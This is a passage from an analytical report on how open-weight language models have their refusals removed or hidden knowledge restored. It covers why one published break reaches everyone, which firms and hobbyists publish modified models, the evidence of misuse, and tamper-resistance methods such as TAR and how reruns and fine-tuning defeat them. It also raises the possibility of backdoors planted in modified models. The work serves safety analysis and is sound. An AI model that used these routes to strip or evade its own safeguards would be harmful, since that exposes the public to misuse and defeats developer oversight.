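| $20,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $200,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| $10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cost of the attack from $50 to $20,000 stops 99% of the attackers if nobody shares results, but none of them if everyone does. At $200,000 only one person can afford the attack, and if that person publishes the result, the number of misusers rises from one to a thousand.

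The rule assumes that *F* is the same for everyone, which is a simplification. A skilled team spends less on failed attempts than a beginner, and a laboratory that already owns the right data doesn't have to collect it. Someone with $5,000 and the right experience may succeed where someone else would spend $50,000 and fail. A stricter rule would compare each attacker's budget with what the attack would cost that attacker.

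### Best shots

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s. A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, and economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when there is a single prize and anyone's effort might win it.

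A published modified model is a best-shot good for the people who want one, though it is bad for everyone else. One successful attack is enough for everyone who wants the model, and weak attempts can't be combined to replace it.

Hirshleifer showed that people provide too little of an ordinary public good and that the shortfall is worse in the best-shot case. Each person would rather wait for somebody else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where people contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory.

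Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security. He was thinking of the people who keep a system running, but the mathematics works equally well for people trying to break one. Let *b* be what success is worth to a person, *c* the cost of a unit of effort, and *P*(*x*) the chance of success after *x* units. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*bP*(*x*) − *cx*,

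and so continues until one more unit of effort would cost more than it is expected to bring in. In Varian's model, only the person with the highest ratio of *b* to *c* makes any effort, and everyone else uses the result. That person need not be the richest. A billionaire with no use for a modified model will spend nothing on it, while a skilled hobbyist who badly wants one may work on it for months.

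The shortfall can be large. If we assume *P*(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − *c*/*b*, so an attacker who values success at twice the cost of a unit of effort will stop at a 50% chance. If 1,000 people each value success as much as the attacker does, as a group they would want about eleven times as much effort, for a 99.95% chance. They won't get it while the attacker pays alone, but they might if they pooled their money or if a company raised it from them as customers.

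Refusal removal doesn't fit the free-riding model very well, because that model has one person doing all the work, whereas many producers attack the same base models. Presumably they enjoy it or want the credit, so they don't stop when somebody else has finished. Free riding should be a bigger obstacle to expensive attacks.

### Broken copy protection

In 2002 four Microsoft employees made a similar argument about pirated music, films and software. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, starts from three assumptions: some users will always get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, people will copy whatever interests them, and fast connections link those people together. On the first assumption, every form of copy protection eventually leaks popular material, because some users, "possibly experts", will defeat it, and the others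 don't need to be experts to get copies.

Biddle and colleagues also discuss systems vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" attacks, in which a method that works on one person's copy works on everyone's. Their example is DVD encryption. Code for defeating it spread on websites and even on T-shirts, although US law in principle made developing such code a crime. Open-weight models have the same weakness, because every downloaded copy is identical. Sellers of protected films could at least design their systems to accept updates after a break, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

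Biddle and colleagues thought that even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because a break wouldn't reach everyone. The maximum-budget rule therefore applies only when a network connects the attacker who publishes a break to everyone else, and for language models the hubs provide one. Biddle and colleagues also excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, since their owners don't usually distribute them. An open model's weights are widely distributed, but a modified version that an intelligence agency keeps for itself is more like a military secret than a film.

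The comparison fits refusals better than missing knowledge. A model trained on well-filtered data is like a disc from which the studio has cut some scenes, and breaking the encryption won't restore them.

### Many small chances

Attacks can fail for reasons other than money, so it can be more realistic to think in terms of chances than budgets. Suppose that each of *n* attackers has a chance *p* of breaking a safeguard and publishing the result. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

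1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each of the 1,055 producers that 10a Labs counted had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking some hard safeguard, the chance of a public break would be about 65%. With one chance in 10,000 each, it would be 10%, and with one in 100, almost 100%. These per-producer chances are invented. For the refusals of today's small models, anyone with a good tool has a close to 100% chance of success.

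Independence means that one attacker's failure has no bearing on whether the next will fail, which is unlikely to be true here. More than half of the new original models in early 2026 were made with Heretic. If a new safeguard defeats Heretic, everyone who relies on Heretic fails, and a hundred more people running it won't help. If the 1,055 producers had only 50 different approaches among them, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of a break would fall from 65% to about 5%.

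The attackers also face the same safeguard, and nobody knows beforehand how good it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no hobbyist producer can break it, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw each producer has a 1% chance of finding. The average chance per producer is still one in a thousand. But with 1,055 producers, somebody will almost certainly find the flaw if it exists, and nobody will succeed if it doesn't, so the chance of a public break is about 10%. The number of attackers is therefore a weaker reason to expect a break than it seemed from the 65% figure.

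The estimate also rises because producers can keep trying for as long as people want the model, and they learn from one another's failures. Their abilities also vary. Most have published only one modified model, while a few have years of practice. If attempts are independent, a break is more likely when producers' chances of success are unequal than when they all have the average chance. One professional team with a 50% chance adds as much to the risk as 693 people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

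### Four tiers of attackers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, divides the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers fine-tune or edit models with public tools on a single server. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build software agents around it. Well-resourced actors can do the same, and also have their own data and about as much money and computing power as a model developer.

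Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, which is a fair description of the lowest tier. Concordia AI and Z.AI don't dispute this, but they answer that either of the top two tiers can remove the safeguards for everyone else. They think this interaction between the tiers matters more than any one tier. A release also reaches all four tiers at once, with no way to exclude any of them. They conclude that developers may have to treat a lower level of capability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

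The two positions are compatible because Bengio and colleagues describe who would carry out an attack, naming highly motivated malicious actors as a concern, while Concordia AI and Z.AI describe who could benefit from one. A survey showing that 99% of users would never fine-tune a model would support Bengio and colleagues' point without weakening Concordia AI and Z.AI's.

Concordia AI and Z.AI have shown that the upper tiers can supply the lowest, but not that they will. They also expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models take so much computing power to fine-tune and run. Releasing a modified version of such a model would mostly help other groups with expensive hardware.

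### Money without a reason to publish

States have the largest budgets and some of the best reasons for secrecy. A state that published a modified model would arm its rivals and its own criminals, and might reveal how its specialists work. An intelligence agency that wants a model to help it break into foreign networks gains more if nobody else has that model. A criminal group that sells access to a modified model would also lose customers if it gave the model away.

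Developers and safety researchers also carry out expensive attacks to find out how bad the consequences would be. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. Bengio and colleagues report that the altered versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. A company that builds such a model to learn whether a release is safe has little reason to publish the altered version.

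The chance formula can take this into account. Let *p* now be an attacker's chance of breaking the safeguard and *q* the chance that the result becomes public if the attack succeeds. With different values for each attacker, and independent attempts, the chance of a public break is

1 − (1 − *p*₁*q*₁)(1 − *p*₂*q*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ*q*ₙ).

An intelligence agency with a 90% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of publishing contributes slightly less than a hobbyist with a 0.1% chance of success who always publishes. A company with a 50% chance of success and a 20% chance of publishing contributes as much as about 105 such hobbyists. These figures are also invented, but with similar ones the company matters most, because it has a reasonable chance of both succeeding and publishing.

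The people who publish most readily tend to have little money. Of the modified models that 10a Labs found, 41% have 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on home computers. But some publishers have funding from others. If hobbyists were the only publishers, a safeguard that cost $100,000 to break might hold for a long time, even though thousands of organizations could afford the attack.

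### Sponsors and commissions

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, created the Dolphin family of modified models. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began giving grants to open-source developers, and Hartford was among the first to receive one. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) announced the program for the firm in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*. They wrote that small teams often lacked the resources to finish their projects, and listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work that move open-source AI forward.

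Hartford told 404 Media, in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that Andreessen Horowitz had paid for all the computing power Dolphin needed and had no control over the project. The money was a grant, so the firm didn't expect a financial return, and it did not disclose the amount. Dolphin's budget therefore depended on what a rich sponsor chose to give and very little on Hartford's own savings.

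Hartford had no qualms about publishing. He argued that software on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster does, and that companies offering a service should choose its restrictions. He also said the information was already in the base model, which makes Dolphin a case of refusal removal.

Venice.ai commissioned its model from the Dolphin team for a more commercial purpose, to use in its paid service. According to 10a Labs, the producers fine-tuned the model and also edited its weights directly. Venice reports that the model refuses only 2.2% of requests in its test. Dolphin calls the project a collaboration and credits another company, Targon, with providing the eight B200 chips (Nvidia's successors to the H100) used for training. Venice supplied the demand, Dolphin the skill and Targon the hardware, so none of them had to be able to pay for everything.

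Repackaged copies then brought the model to people who had never heard of Venice. The partners have since repeated the arrangement. According to Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, a second model, also trained on Targon's chips, became the default for all Venice users.

Venice has a business reason to let others have a model that it ordered for its own customers. It sells the convenience of hosted models, and most of its customers presumably don't want to run a 24-billion-parameter model at home, so giving away copies loses it few sales and advertises its name. Any company that earns its money from hosting has a similar reason to release weights.

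In Varian's terms, a commission deals with the free riding that otherwise limits best-shot efforts. A company that expects thousands of customers can spend in proportion to what the tampered model is worth to all of them, while a lone producer would stop spending much sooner.

### Firms that publish on their own account

Nous Research, a startup that trains models on other companies' open weights, has a larger budget than most sponsors are likely to give. According to VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*, the company raised $65 million in 2025 and used 192 B200 chips to train Hermes 4, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Training that version took 71,616 chip-hours, or about 16 days on all 192 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $290,000.

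Nous designed Hermes 4 to refuse as little as possible. On the company's own test of requests that models tend to refuse, Hermes 4 answered 57.1%, compared with about 17% for the closed models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It still refused fairly often, so other producers' models are probably more compliant. Nous published all the weights to support open research, according to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report*.

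Most of that $290,000 went toward improving the model's reasoning, and removing refusals alone would have cost far less. But a publisher evidently had that much to spend on a single model and gave the result away.

Computing power can also come from many contributors. Nous Research trained a later model, the 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3, on Psyche, its system for combining computers across the internet. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the model scored higher than any other popular open or closed model on the company's refusal test. Nous also trained and published a version in the ordinary way. With Psyche, a group of enthusiasts could conceivably assemble more computing power than any of them could rent, although a funded company built the system and ran this project.

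Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, altered a model for its own reasons. In early 2025 it wanted to use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, but R1 either avoided subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors or answered with the party's official positions. According to eWeek, Perplexity's staff wrote that they couldn't make use of R1's reasoning without first dealing with this. They retrained R1 and published the weights.

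Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes a test of more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, and reports that the altered model did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. It also lists 57,030 downloads in a single month, 12 compressed versions and 11 fine-tuned models based on it. The model's page in Ollama's registry shows another 405,500 downloads, though that total includes a 70-billion-parameter version, which is much easier to run.

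Perplexity paid to remove political censorship from a very large model, preserved the model's abilities and then gave the weights to everyone. A hobbyist would have found each of those steps hard. The case shows that an established firm will do this, but it is not evidence that a well-known company would publish a model that helps with weapons or crime. The censorship was not a safeguard meant to prevent harm, and the model card has no results for requests about either subject.

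Unlike states, these companies can explain in public what they did and why, and the explanation helps them find users. A wealthy attacker is more likely to publish when the change looks legitimate.

### Leaks

An attacker who means to keep a modified model secret may fail, because any staff member with access to the file could leak it. By the chance formula, if 100 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10%. An organization can reduce that chance by giving fewer people access, which is harder if it wants to use the model widely.

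Past incidents give little help in choosing realistic numbers. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model is a poor guide, because Meta had given the weights to many outside researchers. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A successful thief might leave no public trace, so this is only mildly reassuring. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

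Theft may not lead to publication either. If one intelligence agency steals a modified model from another, only two organizations have it, and the thief has the same reasons for secrecy as the victim. A disaffected employee or an activist is more likely to put it online. The calculation should therefore include secretive attackers but give them much less weight.

The claim about the richest attacker therefore holds only among attackers who would publish. A safeguard has to withstand the best-resourced of them, whose budget includes money from sponsors and customers. A small company that has a few hundred thousand dollars and regularly publishes its work makes the model more dangerous in other people's hands. A state that has a billion dollars and keeps its attack secret can do great damage itself, but it doesn't add to the danger from anyone else.

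### Who would publish restored knowledge

These examples all concern which requests a model refuses. A developer that has filtered hazardous knowledge out of its training data must instead ask whether anyone would pay to restore that knowledge and publish the resulting model.

The surveys of Hugging Face could have missed such a model, because 10a Labs and the others were looking for models that no longer refuse requests and searched largely for words such as "uncensored". A producer who had added dangerous biological knowledge to a model could give it any name. The lack of a known case in a field such as biological weapons is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

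Concordia AI and Z.AI mention research in which teams adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to measure the added risk. So people with enough skill and money have attempted this kind of tampering, but their purpose gave them no reason to share the results.

The known publishers' motives for removing refusals don't extend easily to restoring capabilities. Venice's customers want a model that doesn't lecture them, and few would pay extra for one that knows more about pathogens. Hartford's argument that owners should decide how their software behaves supports removing refusals, but it doesn't oblige anyone to collect missing information. A company that advertised weapons knowledge could also expect trouble with the law and its investors. The largest budget among willing publishers is therefore probably much smaller for capability restoration than for refusal removal, even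 though restoration costs more. People who want to cause indiscriminate harm would be willing to publish, but they would still have to pay for the work.

Adding a scientific subject to a model differs from training it for role-play more in motive than in technique. Dolphin's second model for Venice went through two rounds of continued pretraining, which is further training of the kind that gives a model most of its knowledge. The purpose was role-play, but a producer could add a scientific subject by using the same process with different text.

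Some publishers might also restore hazardous knowledge without thinking of it as tampering. Much of what developers filter out is dual-use, valuable for medicine as well as for weapons. A biotechnology company that found that an open-weight model lacked virology knowledge might train it on the scientific literature and publish the result for other researchers, much as Perplexity published its version of R1. For filtered knowledge, the best-resourced attacker who publishes a model may be a legitimate laboratory that wants a more useful assistant.

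## What later users still have to supply

Someone who downloads a modified model avoids the first attacker's costs but still pays *v*, the cost each user bears separately. In an earlier example, *v* was $20. That may be about right for a person who owns a suitable computer and wants an erotic story, but it is far too low for someone who wants to build a weapon, because most of what that person needs isn't in the model file.

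### A computer, or somebody else's

The main hardware requirement is memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that the most common size among modified models was 8.1 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Larger models can also run on modest machines, though slowly. For *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) ran compressed models of up to 14 billion parameters on a laptop with 32 GB of memory and no separate graphics card.

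Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. That would take at least 18 H100 chips, which would cost $54 an hour even when idle, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. This logistical problem disappears for every user once one company or group hosts a modified version as a service. Hosting spreads the cost of hardware across users, much as a published file spreads the cost of the attack. If 100 people used the service at the same time, each person's share of the chips would cost 54 cents an hour.

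Services like this already exist for smaller models. 10a Labs reports that Venice, besides the model it commissioned, sells access to another company's model that somebody altered with Heretic. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that run on uncensored models, and about three in ten of the sites are free. 10a Labs also found 110 GitHub projects that connect to the messaging app Telegram, where users can talk to a modified model without installing it. Large marketplaces had almost none of these models, at least in October 2025. Sokhansanj found one that month among the 529 models on OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models.

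The operator of a hosted model can read requests, keep records and close accounts, and the police can demand those records. A person planning a serious crime may therefore prefer to run a weaker model at home.

### Lost quality

Removing refusals can damage a model, and a high download count doesn't mean that a version is undamaged. *Gemma 4 E4B*, by Abliterlitics, a project that examines modified models, compares 23 altered versions of a small Google model with the original. The most downloaded, with 796,331 downloads, solved 66% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 87% for the original. That version also gave blank answers to 24 of 400 harmful requests and ran out of space on another 39. Yet most of the 23 versions did slightly better than the original at math, so this much damage is avoidable.

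The losses can also be uneven. The version of Qwen3.5-27B with 216,000 downloads scored less than one point below the original on a broad test of knowledge, but about six points below it on questions that test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Its producer calls the method crude.

Other changes are harder for a user to notice. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) collected 21,600 predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall, half from two original models and half from versions altered to remove refusals. The originals never refused this task, but the altered version of Google's Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did so 7.4 points more often. None of the four models showed any skill at picking shares. When asked to criticize their own predictions, both altered models used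 fewer words that express uncertainty, which could make a wrong answer more convincing.

How much a loss matters depends on the task. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers a larger Google model. The version that complied most often never finished reasoning on 24% of the math problems, compared with 7.6% for the original. When it did finish, it was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the original. A person can see that an answer is missing and rephrase the question. If failures are independent, a program that must complete ten such steps in a row without help would finish all ten about 6% of the time with this version, compared with 45% with the original.

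Lost quality is therefore a small problem for someone who wants a story or a persuasive email, since they can judge the result by reading it. It seriously hinders long automated tasks and endangers anyone who follows technical instructions they can't check.

### Trusting the uploader

A downloader usually knows little about the producer and has to trust the description. One of the 23 Gemma versions that Abliterlitics tested was advertised as uncensored but complied with 123 of the 400 harmful requests, the same number as the original. Two others had different names but identical weights, yet they scored 99.3% and 98.5%, so a gap of about a point between versions probably doesn't reflect a real difference.

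Careless packaging can also make a good model perform badly. The altered Gemma 4 that Fafuła downloaded came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The template garbled the instructions, and an ordinary user would probably have blamed the model for the results. Fafuła had to discard them and rerun that part of the experiment with the original template.

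A file that doesn't work wastes the user's time, but one with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a certain trigger, could do more harm. For example, a producer could train a model to write sound code except when working on a particular company's software, where it would add a security flaw. A user can find out in minutes whether a model refuses requests, but testing for a backdoor is very hard without knowing its trigger.

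None of these studies documents a planted backdoor in a modified model, but they weren't designed to find one, so they are little evidence of how common backdoors are. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that most models now come in a file format that is more secure than older formats. The format helps protect a computer from malicious code hidden in the file, but it can't reveal what a producer has trained into the weights.

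Trust probably matters most to users with something to lose. A company would be reckless to run a model from an anonymous source on customer data. Someone who wants role-play can accept the risk. A fraudster may have to accept it, because criminals can't easily complain if they are cheated.

### Falling behind newer models

The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which NPR cites. A modified version of last year's open-weight model could therefore be almost two years behind. To replace it, a user only has to download a modified version of the newer release, if someone has already attacked that release.

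Many users don't seem to mind an old model. In their 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found MythoMax-L2-13b behind 18 of the 52 websites, more than any other uncensored model. It derives from Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023. Most of these sites offer sexual role-play, and a two-year-old model is evidently good enough for that.

A modified model's age matters more in hacking, because defenders also use AI. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws in their software may keep an advantage over attackers using open models. An old modified model may still find flaws in neglected systems, but it's less useful against a company that checks its code with the latest models.

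### Compliance, assistance and harm

A compliance rate measures how often a model goes along with requests. It doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone, and even a helpful answer may never lead to harm.

The 80% compliance rate that Sokhansanj found for modified models includes partial answers. Only about 3% of their responses were errors or nonsense, so the models remained coherent, but Sokhansanj did not test whether their instructions would work. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how harmful answers were from 1 to 5. Uncensored models averaged 4.24, compared with 1.94 for models with safeguards. GPT-4o also judged only the text, so confident but useless instructions could score highly.

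Carleo and colleagues wanted examples of insecure code to train programs that detect security flaws. They asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to put a common flaw into safe software, and measured both the models' willingness and their ability to do it. They checked the results with three scanning tools, and two of the researchers reviewed whatever the tools flagged.

The 14-billion-parameter model refused every request before the researchers removed its refusals, and afterwards it succeeded 88–97% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model had hardly ever refused, so tampering gave its users almost no benefit. With its refusals removed, it still succeeded only 25–48% of the time.

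The same distinction applies to terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports on the pilot in which two models without refusals complied with almost every request. It warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines. Across all 27 models, about a third of responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. It gives no separate figure for the two modified models, so it isn't clear how much of their help was useful.

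The pilot used single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 types of misuse. A real user can ask follow-up questions, so Tech Against Terrorism regards the pilot's results as a minimum.

How much a modified model adds depends on how much help people can get without it. In the pilot, presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the same technical content. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Since only two of the 27 were modified, at least 13 of those 15 still had their safeguards. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes another test in which eight of ten leading chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses.

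A person willing to lie can already get a good deal of help from ordinary models. A modified model raises that person's compliance rate from perhaps 42% to 89% or more, a smaller gain than the one from 17%. It also removes the need to invent a story for each request, and if it runs at home, no provider can notice a pattern and report it.

There is even less evidence of harm. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and it links these cases to more than 70 deaths. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the group's announcement doesn't attribute any case to a modified model. A link to a death also doesn't establish that the attack would have failed without AI.

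### What people are known to do with modified models

Developers can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, so most evidence of how people use it comes from what users choose to make public. NPR collected several cases. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. Someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. Several people on X said they had used modified models to generate pornography. The first two cases show that people with harmful aims know about these models, but NPR reports no resulting attack or fraud.

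Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users gave advice on building cheap alternatives to the criminal chatbots sold elsewhere. Although 32 is a small number, a single listing can reach many readers.

Commercial websites are better evidence of regular use. Of the 52 sites Lin and colleagues identified, 37 offer sexual role-play, 15 offer uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code and 8 offer sexual stories (some offer more than one). One role-play site, Muah.AI, has over 14,000 active users, and its subscriptions start at $19.99 a month. It ran two Dolphin models under new names, which hid their origin from customers. Lin and colleagues cite reports that the site provided role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The company prohibits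 such prompts and has begun removing them, but some users have found ways around the rules.

Applications on GitHub are harder to interpret. 10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless projects, so a tool for summarizing documents would count as ambiguous. The malicious category is also broad, since it includes content that exploits the lack of safeguards as well as hacking and fraud. Here too, an AI model sorted the projects and nobody checked the results.

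Two security professionals who worked with Lin reviewed a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications and judged most to be benign and 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories, while 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine projects devoted to generating malware. The search methods may explain part of the gap, because Lin and colleagues searched for model names and 10a Labs also searched for terms that describe applications. The two teams may also disagree about what is malicious. Neither percentage measures how people use the applications, and most projects in the 10a Labs collection are obscure, with an average of seven stars each.

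### Legitimate uses

Refusals hinder some legitimate work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and that a model must not refuse their legitimate questions. Its researchers measured refusals in 31 public models and removed them from a military one. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that police could use a modified model to simulate possible attacks.

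In another example, from software security, Carleo and colleagues couldn't have made their insecure code with the original 14-billion-parameter model. They published their measurements but kept the modified models private, which shows that a research group can benefit from tampering without adding to the supply of modified models available to others.

Heretic's creator, Weidmann, objects more broadly to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and he believes that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. His argument has some force for politics, sex and fiction, where reasonable people disagree about what a model should discuss, but it is weaker for weapons, where one user's freedom can put many other people at risk.

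Legitimate users also have to supply *v*, and some can do so more easily than criminals can. An army or a security company can buy hardware, test a model properly or remove the refusals itself. A novelist can't do any of this and, like a petty fraudster, depends on public files. Most of the known applications are general chatbots and other everyday tools, so ordinary users may well outnumber criminals, but nobody has counted either group.

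### How much of the work the file does

How much a modified model helps with a harmful project depends on how much of the project consists of producing text.

| Aim | What a modified model can supply | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal sexual text or hate speech | The finished product | Little or nothing |
| Fraud | Messages, scripts and translations | Victims to contact and a way to collect the money |
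| Hacking | Code and advice | A target, and enough skill to test and correct the code |
| Attack with a conventional weapon | Planning help and encouragement | A weapon or materials, and an opportunity |
| Biological or chemical weapon | Whatever the model knows about the subject | Materials, equipment, laboratory skill and any knowledge the model lacks |

For sexual text and propaganda, the file is most of what a user needs. Small, old and slightly damaged models are good enough, and the user can see at once whether the result will do. The file provides nearly as much of what a user needs for fraud, because writing believable messages to many people used to take a lot of work. One of the clearest changes in Sokhansanj's tests was in compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including material for fraud, which rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in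 the modified ones.

Hacking depends more on the user's skill. A beginner may need an old model's help but be unable to tell why the code fails. Experts who can correct the model's mistakes may not need its help in the first place. A stronger model would reduce this problem by testing and correcting its own work.

In a physical attack, information is a smaller part of the task, and much of it is available elsewhere. Modified models may also contribute encouragement. Hunter told NPR that this worries him most, because some models respond to a violent plan with cheerful praise. For an isolated person who hasn't decided whether to act, that could matter more than any technical answer. The concern is plausible, but it rests on what he saw in demonstrations, and ordinary chatbots can also encourage dangerous ideas.

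A biological or chemical weapon requires so much beyond the model file that sharing a restored model saves only a small part of the total cost. Suppose that restoring the model's missing knowledge costs $20,000 and the laboratory work costs $2 million (both figures are invented). A group that downloads the restored model saves about 1% of the total, whereas the user in the earlier example, whose other costs were $20, saved 99.9%.

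Money can be a misleading measure because a project fails if any essential part is missing. A group with $2 million and a laboratory but no expert might be unable to proceed until a model supplied the expertise, and then that 1% would determine the outcome. The model could do this only if it already had the knowledge, because removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge it lacks.

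## How durable a safeguard must be when one break is enough

One published file can undo a safeguard for everyone who downloads it, so a developer needs to know how much effort it takes to produce the first such file. Researchers call a safeguard durable, or tamper-resistant, if it survives deliberate changes to the model's weights. They usually measure durability in fine-tuning steps.

### Steps, tokens and dollars

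In each step of fine-tuning, the training program runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. A claim that a safeguard withstood 1,000 steps means somebody attacked the model with particular data and settings, and after 1,000 adjustments it still refused harmful requests or did badly on a test of hazardous knowledge. An attack with different data or settings might have succeeded in ten steps.

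Steps also vary in size. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, each step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 tokens. Another study might use eight short questions and answers per step, and any step takes more compute on a larger model. Token counts give a better idea than step counts of how much text an attacker needs, but they leave out labor and failed attempts.

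An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. A safeguard could therefore withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps and still fail against these attacks.

If others can share the result, what matters is the price of the cheapest attack that works. Let *c*(*a*) be the full cost of an attack *a*, failed attempts included. The circumvention cost is then

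*F* = min *c*(*a*),

where the minimum covers every attack that defeats the safeguard and leaves the model useful. One successful test proves that *F* is no higher than the cost of that attack. A failed test proves much less, because there may be a cheaper attack that nobody has tried. So a single new attack can overturn a durability claim, but no number of failed attacks can fully confirm one.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

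Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) as the first to make a language model's safeguards strongly resistant to tampering. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program then simulates attacks on the model, checks how each one turns out, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for the weights *θ* that minimize

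*λ*₁ · E[*L*₁(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ · *L*₂(*θ*).

*L*₁ is high when the attacked model has regained the hazardous knowledge, *L*₂ is high when the defended model has lost ordinary abilities, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between them. E is the average over the simulated attacks, so the method optimizes the average outcome and gives no special weight to the worst one.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless expert knowledge that stands in for knowledge about weapons. Guessing gives 25%, and a model without a defense got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. The 2024 paper claims that attackers can't remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps, but the abstract of the 2025 conference version changes this to hundreds of steps.

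In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. They ran each attack five times with the original code, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. This time, the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model. An attacker could therefore have broken the safeguard by rerunning the same attack a few times with different seeds.

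Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the defended model on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. This brought back most of the restricted knowledge, even though the text shouldn't have contained it. So TAR had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. They found similar weaknesses in a second method, RepNoise, which could be undone by fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples.

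Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that such training methods resist tampering for at most several hundred steps in independent tests. Inventors often report that their own methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

TAR has this problem too. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, it lowered the model's harmfulness after the strongest attack by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

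### Ten thousand steps

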